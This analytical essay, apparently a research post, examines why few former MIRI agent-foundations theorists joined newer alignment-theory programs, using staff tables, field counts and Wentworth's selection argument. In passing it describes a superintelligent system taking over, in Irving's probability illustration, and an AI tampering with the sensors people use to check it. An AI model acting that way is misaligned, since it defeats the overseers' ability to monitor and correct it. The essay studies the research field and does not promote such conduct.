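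Fast feedback is the best-documented attraction of experiments. In his slides for a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson wrote that science usually needs data or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers can use either to find out when they are wrong. He thought alignment was only beginning to have either. He seems to have been influenced less by a forecast of imminent danger, since on the podcast AXRP (2023) he called himself a poor forecaster even in his own field.

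Aaronson's doubts about theory have grown with experience. In late 2025, after three or four years of work on alignment, he still had no systematic answer to the question of what a theorist could contribute, only a collection of promising problems, but he remained a theorist. None of these researchers has named pay as a reason for changing method, though people seldom volunteer it. Globes described the salaries and share options that AI companies offer academics as hard to imagine.

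### How much fast feedback is worth

Irving thinks that experiments give better feedback about what AI systems can do than about whether they are safe. While training its Go program, AlphaGo, DeepMind sometimes produced a version that looked superhuman when playing itself but lost badly to a person. The engineers noticed, changed something and tried again, but developers might not get a second attempt if a superintelligent system turned out to be misaligned.

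He illustrated this by supposing that each new generation of superintelligent systems has a 20 per cent chance of being too weak and a 20 per cent chance of taking over. A weak generation costs the company some time, and the next may well succeed. The risk of takeover accumulates, and if the generations are independent, the chance of getting through five without a takeover is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The 20 per cent is only illustrative, but at any figure the company can recover from a weak generation and not from a takeover.

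Experiments may also miss problems that arise only in stronger systems. Irving says that current models can sustain an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy falls, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on today's models therefore cannot show what happens in a debate with hundreds of turns. Researchers can describe such a debate mathematically, but the description may leave out what matters most.

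Irving recalls sketching this disagreement on blackboards with Amodei in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected a sudden change somewhere above human level, where no data are available. A theorist who agrees with Amodei has good reason to move into experiments, while one who agrees with Irving has a reason to stay in theory or to design small experiments that imitate conditions above human level.

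### Have the companies placed too few bets?

When Resolution launched, its founders wrote that most safety research at AI companies had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Irving said much the same to 80,000 Hours. He said the large companies share a plan to train a model to have a good character, use AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

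Irving himself described considerable variety among the companies. Anthropic mostly explains to its models what good behaviour is and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules and wants its models to defer more to people. Irving knew less about Google DeepMind's approach. He added that the companies have chosen quite different technical safeguards. All this could count as one bet or several. The differences would help if one company's version of character training is better than another's, but not much if good behaviour fails to carry over to superintelligence under any version.

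The claim that the research is mostly experimental has better support. Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, described recent progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical", although he was talking about the whole field. He is not a fully independent source, because he was speaking at a workshop run by UK AISI, where Irving was chief scientist, and Aaronson's group has the same main funder as Resolution. Irving also had an organisation to promote, and the case for it depends partly on the companies neglecting theory.

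Google DeepMind's published work is the main evidence against Irving's statement that companies do "hardly" any theory. Its staff proved new theorems about debate in 2023 and 2025, and had a computer check one of them. Still, two known theorists at one company are consistent with his statement. Companies may do more theory than they publish. Aaronson signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and Irving has not worked at an AI company since 2024, so neither the public record nor Irving's impressions would reveal a small internal group.

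Irving attributes the shortage to habit. Experiments have worked better than theory in machine learning for decades, and researchers at the companies see them succeed every day. He added that the companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want it but still aren't doing it. OpenAI did persuade a Fields medallist to work on safety in July 2026, but by September he was setting up his own institute.

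## What the staff lists show together

Public sources connect 36 people with theoretical research at the newer programs. Three came from agent foundations, and all three joined Resolution in 2026. Nine were newcomers and six were transfers. The earlier work of the other 18 is too poorly documented to classify. If a few of them also came from agent foundations, the number from that field could double.

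### One table and two shares

| Program | Researchers traced | Absorbed | Newcomers | Transfers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Timaeus | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Simplex | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| UK AISI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Resolution | 11 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| AI companies | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Different people in all | 36 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |

The program rows add up to 42 because Geoffrey Irving appears three times, and Jacob Pfau, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden appear twice each. The bottom row counts each of them once, in the category they had at their earliest program. The table leaves out Alex Holness-Tofts and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who worked on operations, strategy or outreach, and Jacob Tsimerman, who founded an institute instead of taking up his post at OpenAI. The company row covers Irving, Scott Aaronson, Boaz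 Barak, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras.

Three of the wider group of eight MIRI theorists (38 per cent) joined Resolution, and none is documented as having joined any of the other programs. If the four who remain unclassified all turned out to have taken machine-learning theory posts, seven of the eight (88 per cent) would have joined some program.

Three of the 11 researchers traced at Resolution (27 per cent) came from agent foundations. Across all 36 people, the share known to have that background is 8 per cent. It would be 58 per cent if everyone whose background is unknown also came from agent foundations, which is very unlikely but can't be ruled out from the lists alone.

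There is some evidence about a few of the unknowns. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of who works on what, lists Jeremy Gillen of Resolution's Agent Foundations team under corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The survey also cites David Matolcsi's critiques of ARC's and Vanessa Kosoy's research programs. He must have studied agent foundations closely to write the critique of Kosoy's, though it may never have been his main work. Under UK AISI's theory work, the survey lists four people who are not in the table: Simon Marshall, Will Kirby, Martin Soto and David Africa. Elsewhere it cites someone named Soto for a critique of natural abstractions, John Wentworth's theory of concepts, which is part of agent foundations.

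If Gillen, Matolcsi and Soto all turned out to be absorbed researchers, the total would rise from three to six out of 40, or 15 per cent, and ARC and UK AISI would each have at least one. Gillen and Matolcsi seem more likely to qualify than Soto, whose case rests on a shared surname.

These teams are so small that reclassifying one person can change a percentage by 20 points. The individual cases are therefore more informative than the percentages. Three of the five members of Resolution's Agent Foundations team are absorbed researchers, and reclassifying Gillen would raise their share from 60 to 80 per cent. Two of ARC's five full-time researchers in September 2026 were newcomers. Reclassifying Victor Lecomte, whose classification is the less certain of the two, would cut the newcomers' share from 40 to 20 per cent.

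### Two counts of the field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working on technical AI safety, twice his figure for 2022. He searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. He puts each organisation in one category. Arb Research sorts people by research agenda, gives a range of FTEs for most agendas, and may list one person under several.

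| Group | McAleese's estimate and category | Arb's estimate and agenda |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4, theoretical AI safety research | 1–10, heuristic explanations |
| Timaeus | 8, interpretability | 10–50, developmental interpretability |
| Simplex | 2, interpretability | 10–50, representation geometry |
| UK AISI | 50, evaluations | 5–10, asymptotic guarantees |
| CORAL | 2, agent foundations | 3, learning-theoretic agenda |
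| Dovetail and Orthogonal | 6, agent foundations | No estimate |
| MIRI | 10, agent foundations, closed in 2024 | No estimate |

Neither count has a category for machine-learning alignment theory. McAleese puts Timaeus and Simplex with groups that reverse-engineer networks, and his figure of 50 people at UK AISI covers all of the institute's technical safety staff. Arb's estimate of 5 to 10 is a much better guide to the size of the institute's theory work. But Arb's ranges for Timaeus and Simplex include everyone working on those agendas anywhere, and they are wide enough to fit almost any account of the staff.

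McAleese's agent-foundations figures overstate the decline after MIRI's team closed. The organisations he puts in that category went from 18 FTEs in total to eight, but he lists few people who work outside an organisation, and he omits Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Wentworth. His count therefore excludes researchers who left MIRI and continued the same work independently, and nobody has measured the actual decline.

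Arb gives no total for agent foundations, and adding up the related agendas would count some people twice. Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling, and Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. For tiling, Arb estimates one to ten FTEs but names only Demski, who said in 2024 that he knew of nobody else working on it, so the actual number is probably close to one.

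Outsiders have found errors in both sources. McAleese counted ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a reader from the center told him the number was about 18. The same reader thought McAleese was measuring employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups, which misses many academics and Chinese researchers. Someone from the company AE Studio found that Arb Research's survey listed three nonexistent titles as the company's work, although the links led to real papers with other titles. Arb's team spent only about two hours on each entry and used language models for some of the processing. A name in the survey is therefore worth following up but does not prove that someone held a job.

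The two sources do agree on growth, which McAleese puts at 21 per cent a year and Arb at around 20. At McAleese's rate, a field of 600 gains about 126 people in a year, seven times the number of agent-foundations staff McAleese counted before MIRI's closure. All of those staff could have moved into machine-learning theory without visibly changing the field's total. A search found no 2026 edition of Arb's survey, so both counts predate Resolution. Someone on Arb's team has talked of replacing the annual survey with one that updates continuously.

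### Were there enough agent-foundations researchers to hire?

A shortage of available people may partly explain the zeros, but it does not fully explain why no program except Resolution is known to have hired any of these agent-foundations researchers. Agent-foundations organisations had 18 people before MIRI's team closed. By McAleese's count, ARC, Timaeus and Simplex had 14 FTEs between them in 2025, and adding Arb's estimate for UK AISI's theory work brings that to between 19 and 24, not much more than the 18. Some of MIRI's ten may not have been theorists, and many of the 18 had jobs they wanted to keep, but there were still enough people to fill several posts.

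It could still explain the zeros in combination with chance. Outside Resolution, the programs have six known transfers, but Christiano, Hoogland and Irving founded or led the work they joined. That leaves three people hired from within the field: Jacob Hilton, Wilson Wu and Edmund Lau. Suppose that a third of the theorists available for such jobs came from agent foundations, and that programs chose among them at random. The chance of hiring three people and getting none from agent foundations is then

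(2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30 per cent.

That is likely enough by chance to need no special explanation. If ten of the staff whose backgrounds are unknown also proved to be experienced hires from elsewhere in alignment, the probability would be (2/3)¹³, or about 0.5 per cent, and something other than luck must have kept agent-foundations researchers out of these programs. The assumption of one third is only a guess, since nobody has counted the available theorists. But the calculation shows that the most useful missing evidence is fairly ordinary, such as a CV for each of the unknown staff.

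The scarcity of theory-oriented researchers will matter more as Resolution grows. Even if all 18 joined it, they would make up 30 per cent of a staff of 60 and less than a quarter of a staff of 80.

### Did the work call for other skills?

The Alignment Research Center's 2023 advertisement shows the kinds of problems its theorists worked on. Some were pure mathematics, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Others were informal, including one about gliders, the patterns that travel across the grid in the mathematical Game of Life. Many fell in between, such as repairing a method that passes averages, variances and similar statistics through a computation step by step. A MIRI theorist would have found the informal problems familiar, while the in-between ones better suit a probabilist or a statistical physicist.

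In a reply to Wentworth on LessWrong, a researcher who had once worked for MIRI described a wider gap. They thought MIRI had engaged too little with existing research, especially learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, and they blamed a habit of preferring ideas that MIRI had developed itself. UK AISI builds its theory largely on learning theory and complexity theory, and complexity theory is also close to ARC's work. If the criticism is fair, years at MIRI gave people strong mathematical skills but left gaps in subjects that two of their most likely employers needed.

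Hilton's career suggests that a logician can fill such gaps, though he had years of machine-learning work at OpenAI before he joined ARC. Results from ARC's entrance test would be better evidence, but ARC has not published any by applicants' background. The skills explanation would gain a lot of support if agent-foundations researchers had taken the test and done worse than mathematicians straight from university, and would lose most of its support if they had done as well and still not joined.

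Resolution's agent-foundations researchers now work alongside specialists in debate and singular learning theory. If some of the agent-foundations researchers begin contributing to that research within a year or two, a lack of skill was probably not the main obstacle. If none do, the reason could be a lack of either skill or interest.

### Did they want the jobs, and did anyone offer them?

Theorists who turned down an offer from ARC and theorists whom ARC rejected are both absent from its staff list, so the list can't be used to tell them apart. There is no public record of either outcome for any of MIRI's theorists.

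The theorists' work after 2024 suggests that they preferred to pursue their own questions. Arb lists a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, from the year to November 2025, on how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another, such as pressure and molecules in explanations of the weather. Garrabrant's activities between leaving MIRI and joining Resolution are otherwise undocumented, but he had evidently continued to do the same general kind of theory. The survey also reprints a passage in which Demski recalls that his and his colleagues' interests had tended to drift apart for a decade. Then, one spring, a conversation with Garrabrant after a talk became unusually concrete, and over the next few weeks the group seemed to find common ground. Feeling that their own questions were finally coming together would have given them a good reason not to take up someone else's.

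Between mid-2024 and 2026, a new employer, Resolution, offered former MIRI theorists the chance to keep their agenda and work as a team, and three of them joined. The number of former MIRI theorists did not change in that period and their skills probably changed little, so this is the best evidence that the earlier obstacle was the jobs available and what the theorists wanted from them.

This is not conclusive, because Resolution also offered secure salaries to people who had been living on grants and donations for two years. The money and the company of colleagues alone might have been enough to attract them. One way to find out is to ask the three whether they would have accepted the same salary to work on debate or singular learning theory. An offer that one of them had declined from ARC or Timaeus would be stronger evidence, since people are not always good at predicting what they would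 have done.

The explanations can also overlap. A logician might not have applied to a program that wanted experience in complexity theory, and no records would show them as either uninterested or unqualified. Application data would separate these cases only if they included people who considered applying and decided against it.

### Wentworth's account of whom the field selects

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth took it as given that most alignment researchers were "streetlighting", like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He tried to explain why they did this, and his explanation does not depend on any particular employer.

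His main answer is selection. Alice and Bob, two invented graduates, enter the field together. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether they make a catastrophe less likely.

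The effect builds up quickly. Suppose 50 people start on the hard problem and 50 on the easy one, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave each year. After three years, about six people are left on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one. The easy problem then has about 85 per cent of the remaining researchers, although nobody changed their mind about which problem mattered more. Wentworth pointed out that the model works the same way even if the easy problem is the right one to work on.

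Wentworth added that newcomers tend to "flinch" from hard problems before selection has any effect. For example, someone realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier, justifying the choice later. He thought that AI companies select among ideas in a similar way, because an executive who wants to race ahead and also have a safety strategy will favour the adviser whose views seem to allow both.

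He blamed much of this on recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. These clubs mostly brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thought progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the formal qualification, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He wanted the field to recruit physicists and let them form a largely separate community, and he saw the ILIAD conference as a small start.

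MIRI behaved a little like Alice when its leaders concluded they were not getting anywhere and turned to policy. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat kept working on the hard problem, but they may be exceptions, because anyone who gave up agent foundations entirely would be hard to find in a search of alignment programs. On this model, programs may also have absorbed few researchers because some potential recruits quit before any program could hire them.

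Wentworth's description of recruits fits the theory programs badly. Of the nine newcomers, at least three came from physics (Mike Winer, Paul Riechers and van Wingerden), and Murfet and Aaronson were already professors. They are much the sort of people he wanted. But the nine work in a small part of a field of about 600 people, so they are weak evidence about the undergraduates he had in mind.

LessWrong readers disagreed sharply about the post. One hostile reviewer argued that much of what he described was researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer also said he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS fellows. MATS has supported 446 researchers, so its records could settle that point. The reviewer thought the post's proposed remedy amounted to recruiting smarter people. The reviewer also repeated another commenter's point that most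 work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway, and found it odd to expect better of alignment.

A more favourable reviewer found the accounts of flinching and recruitment insightful, but objected to the idea that researchers must always face the central problem directly, since people with well-developed taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. That would describe some of MIRI's own theorists well.

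ILIAD's participants were divided too. According to the hostile reviewer, Kosoy liked the post, while Gietelink Oldenziel complained that Wentworth had not tried to understand the work he criticised. One of the conference's organisers said they shared some of Wentworth's concerns but were uneasy about ILIAD being drawn into a culture war. The organiser considered research on debate vitally important, although Wentworth had used it as his example of work chosen because it is easy.

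The researcher MIRI used to fund agreed with Wentworth that theorists needed their own community, with separate organisations, conferences, training and perhaps journals. Resolution has done nearly the opposite by putting agent foundations inside a large organisation where most people study trained systems. If Wentworth is right, the team will come under pressure to produce the same kind of tangible results as its colleagues.

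### People who might once have joined MIRI

Staff lists can't show whether a newcomer would otherwise have gone into agent foundations. In 2022, ARC was taking interns, while MIRI had stopped trying to enlarge its Agent Foundations team. A mathematician who finished a doctorate that year and joined ARC would appear in the table as a newcomer. But if they would have gone to MIRI a few years earlier, ARC gained a theorist whom agent foundations lost. If three of the nine newcomers were in this position, the new programs would have diverted as many people from agent foundations as they have absorbed.

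Eric Neyman is a plausible candidate. As a doctoral student at Columbia, he worked on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which combines the theory of rational belief with the study of algorithms and is clearly related to logical induction. But he has not said publicly that he considered MIRI, and someone with his training had many other options.

The physicist who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had been curious about ARC since it opened in 2021 because it was known for being unusually theoretical and abstract. A decade ago, someone looking for that kind of research would probably have found MIRI, but one visitor's recollection cannot show what a generation of mathematicians would have done.

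MIRI's pessimism may also have diverted people. The researcher it had once paid thought that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. A student who took this seriously would have chosen another subject even if MIRI had still been hiring. The field still had places for newcomers, since the same researcher's program had room for strong mathematicians, including some who would contribute little to the philosophy.

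People kept entering agent foundations. Alfred Harwood, whom Arb lists under that agenda, has a doctorate in physics from University College London and became interested in the subject at AI Safety Camp in January 2024, the month MIRI announced its turn to policy. MATS sends people to both ARC and experimental groups, so one can't tell from a fellowship which kind of theory someone would otherwise have chosen. Asking newcomers where else they had applied, and whether they had heard of MIRI's research at the time, would be more useful.

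Diversion is a less convincing explanation for Timaeus and Simplex. In another LessWrong exchange, one commenter argued that MIRI had plenty of money but still judged agent foundations not worth funding, and that this should count against neglected approaches in general. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were probably right about the research MIRI had funded, but that their judgment did not apply to all related research. This commenter was optimistic about natural abstractions, singular learning theory, computational mechanics and the study of agents with incomplete preferences. As far as they knew, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had ever considered any of these except natural abstractions. If so, Murfet and Riechers brought in theories that MIRI's leaders had not been looking for, and there is little reason to think that either would otherwise have worked at MIRI.

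The commenter also used "agent foundations" more broadly than the table's definition, which counts singular learning theory as machine-learning alignment theory. Under the broader usage, Wu and Lau count as absorbed researchers because they had worked on singular learning theory. This raises the total from three to five of the 36, or 14 per cent, and the counts for ARC and UK AISI are no longer zero.
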